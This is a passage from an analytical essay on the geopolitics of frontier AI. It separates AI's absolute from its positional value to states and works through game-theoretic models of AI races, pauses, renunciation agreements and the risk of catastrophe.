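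A national model built for autonomy is also hard to classify as absolute or positional. Suppose C builds a system that is worth 20 a year to it, compared with 30 for A's. C may go on buying A's better system, but it would now lose only 10 a year if A cut it off. C's own system is valuable mainly because A can no longer demand as much, and this gain for C is a loss of leverage for A. Yet C does not have to be ahead of anyone. A model that can keep hospitals and tax offices running may be good enough, and France can have one without making it any harder for South Korea to do the same, whereas only one state can be in first place.

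The Moon landing shows a weakness in the parity test. Had Soviet cosmonauts landed in 1970, the two countries would have been equal in capability, but the Americans would have kept the prestige of being first, even though it came entirely from beating a rival. The test can be fixed by imagining that both countries landed on the same day. The prestige of being first then disappears, so it correctly counts as positional.

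Contests for prestige can produce something useful. Gilady also studies the expeditions that states sent in the 1760s and 1870s to watch Venus pass in front of the Sun. She treats them as conspicuous consumption, but astronomers used the observations to measure the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and that knowledge was useful to every country.

### What governments want

Governments tend to mix absolute and positional value when they explain their AI plans. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for global dominance in AI and argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. It also promises new drugs, new materials and scientific breakthroughs as rewards for winning, although their value is mostly absolute.

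Dodge and Hochberg, who want a tougher policy, complain that the plan lacks geopolitical perspective and mentions China only twice. They also quote the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which says "a decent peace" is possible on terms favourable to Americans but acceptable to China. Such a peace would still be a positional aim, though a milder one than dominance.

China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same month, at a conference in Shanghai. The plan emphasises cooperation, shared infrastructure, safety and help for poorer countries, and comes with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. On its face, nearly all of this concerns absolute value. Dodge and Hochberg interpret it as a bid to set the rules and slow down the United States while China catches up. Their article offers no direct evidence of Beijing's intentions, but a state that founds an international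 organisation usually gains influence in it.

Britain, a middle power, published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The plan aims for faster growth and better public services, and also for British companies at the frontier, so that the country does not depend entirely on AI made elsewhere. The European Union's AI Continent Action Plan commits it to becoming "a global leader" in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the plan as an example of competitive thinking, but there can be several global leaders, so the goal is closer to being among the leaders than to being first.

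| Plan | Mainly absolute aims | Mainly positional aims |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New drugs, materials and science; higher productivity | Global dominance; military advantage; influence through exports of American AI |
| China | Shared infrastructure; safety; help for poorer countries | A larger say in the rules, if its critics are right |
| Britain | Growth; better public services | Companies at the frontier; less dependence on foreign suppliers |
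| European Union | Wider use of AI in industry and public services | A place among the global leaders |

Standards have both absolute and positional value. Every country benefits if AI systems from different makers can work together safely, whoever writes the rules. But the country that writes them can favour its own companies or values, and that advantage is positional.

The plans also differ in candor because they have different audiences. The American plan is written largely for American companies and voters, who welcome talk of winning, while the Chinese plan is written for foreign governments, which would object to any stated aim of dominating them. The table therefore doesn't show that China cares less about its position, and Anthropic notes that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces.

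### The case for a lead

Anthropic's essay, published in May 2026, argues in detail for an American lead. It describes the best American models as at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argues that the United States and its allies could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, and prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model.

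The benefits Anthropic sees in a lead of that size are almost all positional. American defenders could repair software before China had a model able to find the same flaws. American strength would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing in negotiations on trade and AI. Democracies would also have time to set the rules for AI before authoritarian governments had equally capable systems.

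Two parts of the argument concern more than relative position. First, Anthropic expects companies and governments in a close race to cut corners on safety, so a comfortable lead could make a catastrophe less likely for everyone. Second, governments need many human enforcers to repress a population, and Anthropic fears that AI could replace them. If so, Chinese citizens would suffer from their own government's success, but a calculation of AI's worth to either the American or the Chinese state could easily omit that harm.

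Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from many of the restrictions it recommends. Its argument may still be right, but governments should want evidence from someone with less at stake.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, had already criticized part of this reasoning in 2025, the belief that a country should give up AI regulation to stay ahead. He argues that AI is software and spreads too fast for a lead to last, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also thinks that a race without rules makes the countries in it less secure, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and pushes developers to deploy systems they can't control.

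His point about regulation does not count directly against Anthropic, which wants a lead partly to allow more caution. His claim that good regulation often helps innovation has limited support, since he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. His point about how long a lead lasts is more serious. If the 40 in the two-state example represents an advantage worth 8 a year for five years, and B catches up completely after 18 months, the lead was worth only 12, which may not justify much extra risk.

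Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies have stayed close largely through smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation, all of which governments can restrict. It also argues that a lead in computing power reinforces itself, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and use their models to help build better ones. The disagreement is about whether AI spreads quickly by nature or because of gaps in controls that governments could close. The history so far can't settle this, because no one has yet closed those gaps. Dodge and Hochberg favour strict controls but describe enforcement as leaky, which is a problem for any plan that depends on it.

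Even a lead that lasted might not deter rivals. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival facing such an advantage to consider sabotage before it is too late. Both could be right, since a modest lead might discourage an attack while one that threatened a rival's survival could provoke one. But the leader may not know which kind of lead it has, and its rival may judge the lead differently.

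## Whether the two components can be separated

Dividing AI's value into an absolute and a positional part relies on a short argument:

1. What frontier AI is worth to a state depends on the state's own AI and on its rival's.
2. A government can imagine the rival's AI rising to its own level while everything else stays the same.
3. Any value the state would keep in that case does not come from being ahead, and any value it would lose does.
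4. The two parts therefore add up to the whole gain.

The addition holds by definition, but the assumption that "everything else stays the same" is weak. A rival with better AI also grows richer, buys more weapons and gives in to fewer demands, and those changes may affect gains that looked absolute.

Some scholars would reject the argument at an earlier step because they doubt that any gain is absolute. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller draws on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner to argue that all gains from a bargain are relative. States bargain over things they can divide, such as territory or access to a market, and a bigger share for one means a smaller share for the other. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Miller calls any benefit that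 follows from such an agreement a "dividend" rather than an absolute gain.

This works for borders but not for most of what AI might bring. A vaccine that protects Indian children takes nothing away from Chinese children, and a health ministry cares about the sort of benefit that Miller sets aside as a dividend. Wagner's point does apply to profits from selling the vaccine and to a limited supply of advanced chips.

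### If position is only a means

Powell supported his 1991 reply to realists such as Grieco with a model in which states care only about their own gains but sometimes behave as if they cared about the gap between their gains and those of other states.

The model has two stages. In the first, two states can cooperate or try to exploit each other, and one may come out ahead. In the second, the state that is ahead can attack, and its lead improves its chance of winning. If fighting would bring only small losses, attacking is worthwhile, so a state that cooperates with an exploiter risks losing everything. Both states foresee this, and cooperation breaks down. If fighting would bring very heavy losses, the leader can't gain by using its lead to conquer the other state. That state will still be there to punish cheating by refusing to cooperate again, so cooperation becomes possible.

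The usual argument for long-term cooperation leaves out the danger that a player may not survive. In an example of Miller's, two players each lose 1 per round if they cooperate and 5 if neither does. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if they cooperate and 15 if neither does, which looks like a strong reason to cooperate. But Miller points out that this comparison assumes both players survive to the third round.

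If Powell is right, distinguishing two kinds of value may seem misleading. A state that uses its lead to take territory or money gains the same sorts of things it could have gained from growth, so perhaps all value is absolute and states simply obtain some of it through coercion.

However, the parity test separates gains by their cause, not by what they consist of. A tonne of wheat feeds the same number of people whether a country grew it or collected it as tribute from a weaker neighbour. If the neighbour became equally strong, the country would lose only the tribute.

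What Powell's argument does change is the size of the positional part. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, analysed a later and separate model that makes this easier to calculate. Two states bargain over territory by exchanging offers, and either can stop bargaining and attack. In the simplest version, a state can gain by threatening war only if

p − c > q

where p is its chance of winning, c is its cost of fighting and q is the share it already holds. The whole territory counts as 1.

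Suppose A and B each hold half of a territory worth 200, and a war would cost each of them 20. With equal AI, each has a 50% chance of winning. A can expect 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80 from a war, which is less than the 100 it already has, so it has no reason to fight. Now suppose a lead in AI raises A's chance of winning to 80%. A can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140, and B has to give up 40 to make peace as attractive to A as war. B would expect only 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 from fighting, so it is better off giving up the 40 and keeping 60.

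A has gained 40 without fighting. This could be the positional 40 in the running example, if all of it came from military strength. If B's AI caught up, A's chance of winning would fall back to 50%, and A would lose the threat it used to gain the 40.

If A's lead stays the same but the cost of fighting rises to 40 for each side, A can expect 120 from a war and its lead is worth only 20. If the cost rises to 60 or more, the lead is worth nothing in this bargain. So nobody can work out the positional part from the AI systems alone.

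A lead in AI might bring leverage or prestige even if war were unthinkable. But where its positional value comes from military force, governments can reduce that value without restricting anyone's AI. For example, a state that hides its missiles better makes an attack on it more dangerous for the attacker, which reduces the value of its rival's lead.

Threats may also fail. In Powell's 1996 model, the states always reach a settlement if each knows how willing the other is to fight. War can break out only when they are unsure, because a state may demand too much from a rival it wrongly thinks will back down. If secret AI programmes make military strength harder to judge, A's lead might result in war instead of a concession. Powell also assumes that the balance of power stays fixed during the bargaining, which is doubtful when AI changes every few months.

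### The cost of staying level

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) develops a similar idea in a model where states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter attacks and take territory, but also get its way in other disputes. Two states can save money by limiting their arms, but if one cuts too far, the other would do better to attack. Fearon calls this limit on cuts the "war constraint".

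Arming for deterrence also makes war slightly more tempting to the state that arms. Suppose B spends 10 more on weapons to deter A. B has 10 less for everything else, so peace is worth 10 less to it, and war looks slightly better by comparison. A then has to arm a little more to deter B, which makes peace less valuable to A, and so on. This can happen even if neither state misreads the other's intentions.

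Rivalry can lower the absolute component, because two states may still arm against each other when their AI is equal. Suppose AI gives states A and B benefits worth 75 each in growth, health and science, but each spends 15 on AI weapons to deter the other. Each ends up with 60. The parity test correctly counts all 60 as absolute value, since neither state is ahead, but each would have had 75 without the rivalry.

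The absolute component is therefore what AI is worth to a state whose rivals are equally advanced and still its rivals. It doesn't measure what AI would be worth in a peaceful world. A government that wants to know how much it could gain from arms control should estimate the 15 separately instead of including it in the 60.

### When growth turns into power

A richer state can afford more weapons. If AI adds 60 a year to the incomes of both state A and state B, and each spends 5% of its extra income on arms, each spends 3 more a year and neither gains a military advantage over the other. If AI adds 60 a year to A's income but only 20 to B's, A spends 3 more a year on arms and B spends 1 more. After ten years, A's extra arms spending exceeds B's by 20, even if all the extra income came from better hospitals and factories.

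An absolute gain can thus produce a positional one later, but only when the states gain unequally. If two equal states gain the same amount, the gap between them stays at zero. If the states start unequal, the result depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose A has 10 units of arms and B has 5, and both add 3. The difference is still 5, but A's arsenal has gone from twice the size of B's to about 1.6 times.

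How much an unequal gain matters depends on whether the gap later closes or widens. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, models this for two blocs, a leader and a follower, that are developing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that people can do). A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that grows through its own effects until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

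- the quality of their AI
- how widely they use it in their economies
- how much hardware they have to run it

Each gap can widen the others. Firms use better AI more widely, and wider use provides data and experience that help developers improve it. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware, and that allows still wider use. But the gaps also narrow as the follower copies the leader's methods and builds its own data centres, and as the leader runs out of new places to use AI.

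If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations describe the contest once the leader's initial advantage has faded:

change in quality gap = β × usage gap − a × quality gap

change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap − b × usage gap

Here β measures how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI increases its use. The two gaps would close on their own at rates a and b. If both rates are positive, the blocs converge when βρ is smaller than ab and diverge when it is larger.

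In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, AI progress stalls and the leader's advantages fade quickly. With a and b at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, βρ is 0.005, which is less than ab at 0.0625, so the blocs converge. In another case, learning from use is very strong. With a and b at 0.2 and both β and ρ at 0.9, βρ is 0.81, which is greater than ab at 0.04, so the gaps widen. When both gaps are 1, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year, and the growth speeds up as they widen.

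Divergence can also occur if better AI greatly speeds up the research that produces the next generation. In that case, a becomes negative and the quality gap widens even without wider use. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but the leader can use its higher income to buy chips and build data centres faster than the follower can. The shortage then holds back the follower more than the leader.

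Sytsma tested about 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In a shorter essay of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports that the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 40% to 60% of the simulations, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those cases, AI was speeding up its own progress. The median time to reach that gap was about ten years when AI sped up its own progress, and about 14.5 years when the gap came from wider use and investment alone.

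These percentages depend on the range of inputs chosen for the model, so they aren't real-world probabilities. A quality lead reinforces itself in the model when one parameter is above zero. Sytsma drew that parameter uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five out of eight draws started with a self-reinforcing lead. The top of the range depends partly on an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up in software progress stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. With a narrower range, far fewer simulations might have ended in dominance.

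The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that it works reliably, with no misuse or loss of control. It includes only two blocs, without allies or third countries, and measures income instead of military power. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so. By Powell's argument, even a state with both may be unable to use its wealth profitably against a rival that can defend itself.

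Still, the model shows why a government might object to a deal that makes its rival richer faster, even if the deal contains no weapons. Sytsma also simulated a follower that tries to slow the leader's research and limit its access to hardware. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, these measures prevented the hundredfold gap in over 90% of the cases where it came from wider use and investment, but in only 12% of those where AI was speeding up its own progress. Weaker measures taken earlier worked better than stronger ones taken later, so a follower that waits to see whether a lead will last may act too late.

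The parity test therefore has to keep the rival level for the whole period. If the blocs tend to converge, it matters little in the long run whether B stays exactly level or only starts level. But if they tend to diverge, a small inequality left after B catches up can grow into a large one. A's later income would then include gains from a new lead, and a test that levelled the two states only once would wrongly count those gains as absolute.

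The government must also decide what to make equal. If two states have the same model but one has ten times as many data centres, that state can run ten times as many copies. Giving both states the model may therefore help one far more than the other. For the economic part of the calculation, the test should equalise the quality of AI, its use and the hardware together.

### One system with two uses

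The systems themselves are even harder to divide than the income they produce. A model that spots tumours in scans might also help to spot missile launchers in satellite photographs, and the same chips in a data centre can be used to design drugs or plan a war. Such technology is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

The parity test works here because it divides the value of a system's uses, not the system itself. Suppose an image model is worth 6 a year to A in its hospitals and another 4 because it gives A's army an edge over B's. If B gets an equally good model, A keeps the 6 and loses the 4.

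But A may be unable to give B the 6 without also giving it the means to take away the 4. If B receives the model itself, nothing prevents its army from using it. A could offer to read the scans on its own computers and send back the results, but then B's hospitals would depend on A. So a government can know exactly which part of a system's value is absolute and still have no safe way to transfer only that part.

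The proportions can also change suddenly. A may use 90% of its computing power for business and medicine in a quiet year, then turn half of it over to the armed forces in a crisis. Military planners in both A and B will value A's data centres for what they could do in that crisis. An estimate based only on peacetime use would therefore understate the positional part.

Dual use makes it harder to sort AI systems into those to share and those to withhold. It is less of a problem for the distinction between absolute and positional value, provided that a government counts each system's likely uses in both war and peace.

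### Two ways to reach parity

 The two states reach parity if B catches up. They are equally level if A gives up its AI and comes down to where B is, and for A the difference is large. In the running example, A starts as the only developer:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A develops | 100 | −20 |
| B rises to A's level | 60 | 60 |
| A comes down to B's level | 0 | 0 |

A loses 40 of its 100 when B catches up, but all 100 when A falls to B's level. Both changes end A's lead, so if positional value is defined as whatever A loses at parity, it could be either 40 or 100.

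The parity test uses the first change because it leaves A's own AI as it is. Similarly, one could estimate how much a village shop earns from having no competitor by imagining that a second shop opens across the street. Closing the original shop would also end its monopoly, but it would end all of the shop's income, so it would not show how much came from the monopoly.

Even with this rule, the effect of a rival's AI on a state depends on whether that state already has AI. When B acquires AI, A loses 40 if it already has AI (from 100 to 60), but only 20 if it has none (from 0 to −20), because it then receives spillovers from B. A's own AI is likewise worth 100 to it when B has none and 80 when B has it, the difference between 60 and −20.

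One could average the results of the two orders. A's AI would then be worth 90 to A, and B's AI would reduce A's total by 30, which leaves the 60 that A has when both develop. Economists use averages like this to divide a joint result among its causes, but no government faces the average, because its rival either has the technology or does not when it decides what to do.

The two routes to parity also correspond to different kinds of agreement. Benefit-sharing moves towards parity by raising B. If A shared enough medicines and services to increase B's spillovers from 20 to 50, B would go from −20 to 10. B would still lose 40 from being behind, so benefit-sharing alone would leave it well short of parity. Power-sharing, such as giving B an unrestricted model and the hardware to run it, could close the remaining gap.

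The other kind of equality comes from mutual renunciation, in which A halts its programme, B agrees not to start one, and both end up at 0. Compared with the starting point, B gains 20 and A loses 100. If B had risen to A's level instead, B would have gained 80 and A would have lost 40. Two diplomats could therefore agree that their countries should be equal in AI while having in mind agreements whose value to each country differs by 60.

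### What the split can and can't do

The percentage of AI's value that is positional varies with the situation, even in an example where every number is known. When A is the only developer, 40 of its 100 is positional, or 40%. When both states have AI, none of A's 60 is positional. Yet if A then gave up its AI while the other state kept its own, A would lose 60 in absolute gains and 40 from falling behind but start to receive 20 in spillovers, for a net loss of 80. The positional loss of 40 is half of that. With real states, the cost of war and the speed at which leads fade would add much more uncertainty.

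Comparing offers requires less precision. Suppose A offers B a choice between two packages. The first contains medicines and services worth 25 to B and leaves A's lead as it is. The second contains services worth only 15, but also enough access to advanced AI to halve B's loss from being behind. If that loss is L, the second package is worth 15 + L/2, more than 25 whenever L is above 20. B's advisers can therefore agree to choose the second package even if they disagree about whether L is 30 or 70.

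The same estimate shows what A would give up under each package. A may lose very little by providing medicines, but if its lead is worth 40, halving it would lose A 20. If L could be anywhere from 5 to 100, however, the calculation no longer settles B's choice, and B would need a better estimate of how A might use its lead.

Separating the two components also helps negotiators find out why a government objects to a deal. They can ask whether it would still object if its rival were certain to stay level. A health minister who fears losing new cancer drugs would say yes, because patients would still go without them. A general who fears that the other side will cheat and get ahead would say no. An offer of drugs could therefore address only the minister's objection, and better inspections only the general's.

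Governments won't always be honest about why they want frontier AI. One that wants to keep its military lead may say it wants to help cancer patients, especially in public. Negotiators can test this by offering to supply cancer drugs. If the government accepts them and then raises a new objection that only a continued lead would satisfy, the drugs were probably not its main concern.

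## Why mutual renunciation between equals cancels only the positional part

If states A and B both have frontier AI and both give it up, each goes from 60 to 0 in the running example. Neither state is ahead before or after the agreement, so the positional part is zero throughout. The 60 that each loses is all absolute value, in the form of growth, medicines and science that it would otherwise have had.

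The identity gives the same result whatever the numbers. When both states are at level x, the positional bracket is V(x, x) − V(x, x). When both are at 0, it is V(0, 0) − V(0, 0). Both are zero, so the change in each state's value is

V(0, 0) − V(x, x) = −[V(x, x) − V(0, 0)]

which is the absolute part with a minus sign in front.

The agreement cancels only the positional part of A's loss. If A gave up AI alone, it would lose 80, including the 40 from falling behind. If B gives up AI too, A avoids that 40 but loses the 20 in spillovers, since nobody is building AI any more, and ends up 60 worse off. That remaining loss includes the benefits AI would have brought A's patients, which B's restraint does not replace.

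Two equal rivals that both stop buying missiles save the money and are as safe as before. Renouncing AI can also save them money, such as the 15 that each state spent on AI weapons in the earlier example, but they lose the 75 in benefits.

So if AI carried no danger, A and B would have no reason to renounce it. Each would rather have 60 than 0, even though each would also like the other to stop. Game theorists call this *deadlock*.

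### Adding shared harm

Now suppose AI could cause a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. The chance is 8% if both states develop AI and 5% if only one does, so the expected harm to each state is 80 or 50. Subtracting it from the earlier values gives this table:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop | 60 − 80 = −20 | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Only A develops | 100 − 50 = 50 | −20 − 50 = −70 |
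| Only B develops | −20 − 50 = −70 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Neither develops | 0 | 0 |

If B develops AI, A gets −20 by developing it too and −70 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 50 by developing AI and 0 by holding back. A is better off developing AI in both cases, and so is B, so both develop it and each gets −20, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

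Mutual renunciation is worth 20 to each state here, because each avoids 80 in harm and gives up 60 in absolute gains. If the harm when both develop AI were only 50, each would gain 10 by developing it and would have no reason to renounce it. Two governments that want the same things can therefore disagree about an agreement because they estimate the risk differently. One that puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% would sign, while one that puts it at 5% would prefer to keep developing AI.

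The positional 40 does not affect that calculation. If it were 200, a lone developer would get 210 instead of 50 and the other state would get −230 instead of −70, but the values when both develop or neither does would stay the same. Higher positional stakes therefore make an agreement harder to keep without changing what it is worth to the two states together. If the absolute gain were above 80, however, both states would prefer to develop AI even if inspectors could guarantee that nobody cheated.

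Promises alone don't solve a prisoner's dilemma, but repeating the game may help. Suppose the values in the table recur every year, and that if A breaks the agreement, B restarts its programme a year later and both develop AI from then on. Compared with complying, A gains 50 in the first year and loses 20 in each later year, so it is worse off by the end of the fourth. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, points out that repetition works only if the players are patient, the game has no end and each can see what the other does. He argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. His argument is strongest if a single year's lead could be permanent, because B might then have no chance to retaliate.

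### Survival and control

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI, each of which can keep the agreement or secretly advance. Y is the value a country gets from surviving, apart from any strategic control, and Z is the extra value of having control. If both pause or both race, they divide Z in shares that add up to one. If only one advances and the other doesn't respond, it gets the whole of Z. A country's four possible payoffs are

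both pause = (1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − d

undetected breakout = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

race = (1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − c

waiting while the rival advances = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Here, s is the country's share of control, c is the cost of developing AI and d is the cost of pausing. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. A catastrophe destroys Y and Z, but the country has still paid its costs.

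In Gan's main example, Y is 1, Z is 4 and each country's share of control is a half. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out undetected | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

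This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country is 1.5 better off if both pause than if both race, with 0.9 of that coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs. But each could gain a further 0.7 by cheating.

An agreement can survive without certain detection. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. With a 32% chance of that, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Countries also have to pay for the monitoring, and they will refuse if it costs more than the 1.5 they gain from the pause. (Gan's main concern is that the time available to answer a breakout shrinks while the pause lasts.)

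How tempting it is to cheat depends on the value of control. Keeping Gan's other numbers and subtracting the payoff from pausing from the payoff from a breakout gives

[0.8(1 + Z) − 0.8] − [0.9(1 + Z/2) − 0.2] = 0.35Z − 0.7

The temptation to cheat is 0.7 when Z is 4 and disappears when Z is 2. When Z is below 2, a country does better by complying even if nobody would catch it cheating. If Z were 10, the temptation would be 2.8 and the chance of detection would have to be at least 54% to deter cheating. These figures are calculated from Gan's formulas.

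But lowering Z a little can backfire. The agreement relies on each country's threat to restart if it catches the other cheating, and the threat is believable only if racing is better than waiting. By the same formulas, racing is better by 0.3Z − 0.8, which falls to zero when Z is about 2.67. So if Z is between 2 and 2.67, a country still gains by cheating, and its rival would rather tolerate the cheating than race.

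A very dangerous race has the same effect. In the scenario behind Gan's simulations, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

No one knows whether real governments value control at more or less than twice Y. Gan states that no evidence guides either number, and he doesn't try to estimate them. His formulas are useful for working out what follows from a government's own valuation, but not for estimating that valuation.

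### The winner's advantage

Cheating is also less tempting if losing a race isn't so bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work. They reply to critics who think a state always does better by racing. In their model, a state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0.

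This way of scoring a race goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the model. The winner gets a payoff of 1, a loser gets 1 minus the level of enmity if there is no disaster, and everybody gets 0 if there is one. At full enmity, so scored, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit, so a catastrophe can do far more harm than winning does good.

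In the paper's main model, a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, and how much depends on a measure of technological uncertainty. The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states, with uncertainty at 0.1.

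If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to about 82%. With W at 1, pausing is worth 0.5 to each state, and racing against a paused rival is worth

0.695 − 0.123 × catastrophe cost

where 0.695 is the chance of a safe win and 0.123 is the chance that the racing state wins and causes a catastrophe. The two options are equally good when a catastrophe costs about 1.59 times as much as a safe win is worth. For other values of W, the cost at which a state stops wanting to race is about 2.59W − 1. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 therefore cuts it from 1.59 to 0.81. A safe loser now gets 0.3, so a state has less to fear from keeping the agreement and losing.

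More uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because a state gains less by rushing when luck plays a larger part in who wins. With uncertainty at 0.2, the racing state has only a 68% chance of winning, and the cost needed for a pause with W at 1 falls from 1.59 to 0.76.

If the rival is already racing, a state needs a much stronger reason to pause. The loss from a catastrophe would have to be about 8.9 if W is 1, or 5.9 if W is 0.7.

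W isn't the same as the positional component. Roussel and colleagues use it to cover several things, including hostility between the states, spillovers to the loser and how quickly victory produces a military advantage. Either cheap medicines for the loser or a promise not to attack it would lower W. In the running example, a lone developer gets 100 and the other state gets −20. If 100 counts as 1, W is 1.2, which is higher than the model allows, because a safe loser in the model can never get less than 0.

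Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about catastrophe and may be closer to wanting a pause than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. The institutes are the best evidence, since the letters and polls mostly show what researchers and citizens fear. But a government can pay for safety tests and still want to win, and the American plan of July 2025 called for global dominance. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safely.

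### The missing cost of going without

Neither model has a separate term for the benefits of AI that a state gives up. In Gan's table, a country that pauses keeps Y and its share of Z, and its only cost is d. His list of symbols describes d as a cost of delay, but he requires it to be smaller than the cost of development, so pausing always saves money in his game. He acknowledges that choosing the length of a pause means weighing the cost of delay, and he discounts the future in a separate calculation of how fast one country should develop AI, but he includes neither consideration in the payoffs of his agreement game.

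Suppose AI's contribution to growth and health has an expected value of 1 to any country that develops it. The payoff from a race rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and the payoff from an undetected breakout from 3.2 to 4.2, while a mutual pause is still worth 2.5. The gain from pausing together falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the temptation to cheat rises from 0.7 to 1.7. Deterring cheating would require a 77% chance of detection instead of 32%. If AI's contribution were worth more than 1.5, both countries would rather race than pause.

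Gan could fairly answer that his pause lasts only three years and that companies can keep serving customers with their existing models. At a discount rate of 3%, a three-year delay reduces a benefit of 60 by only about 5. But a temporary pause may prevent less harm than a permanent one. In his simulations, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

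Pausing gives up even less in the model by Roussel and colleagues. After both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely and gets the full prize, worth 1. Pausing together would therefore be better than racing together even if a catastrophe did no damage beyond the loss of the prize. A state that pauses while its equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, which makes sense only if "pausing" means developing the technology slowly and carefully.

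Suppose instead that neither state ever gets the technology if both keep the agreement, so each receives 0, and that a state which breaks it is certain to win because nobody else is trying. With the paper's other numbers, breaking the agreement is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × catastrophe cost. The catastrophe cost would have to be at least 5.67 before neither state wanted to break the agreement, compared with 1.59 in the original model.

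Lowering W no longer reduces the temptation, because a state can't lose to a rival that has given up the technology. A smaller winner's advantage makes it easier for two states to develop AI carefully, but harder to persuade them to do without it. The loser of a race would get something worthwhile from the winner's technology, and both states give that up if they renounce it. With W at 1, both prefer going without to racing if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 2.83, and with W at 0.7 that threshold rises to 3.68.

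### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Researchers disagree about which game governments are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, the countries are more likely to accelerate, and they can get stuck doing so even though both would be better off slowing down together. If the risks exceed the benefits, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model leaves out renunciation, because it assumes that exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence and that the other benefits from adopting it. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,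 2026), adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, and suggests that these could create the conditions for cooperation on preventing the technology's spread.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and to chase rabbits if the other won't. Similarly, each state prefers to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races.

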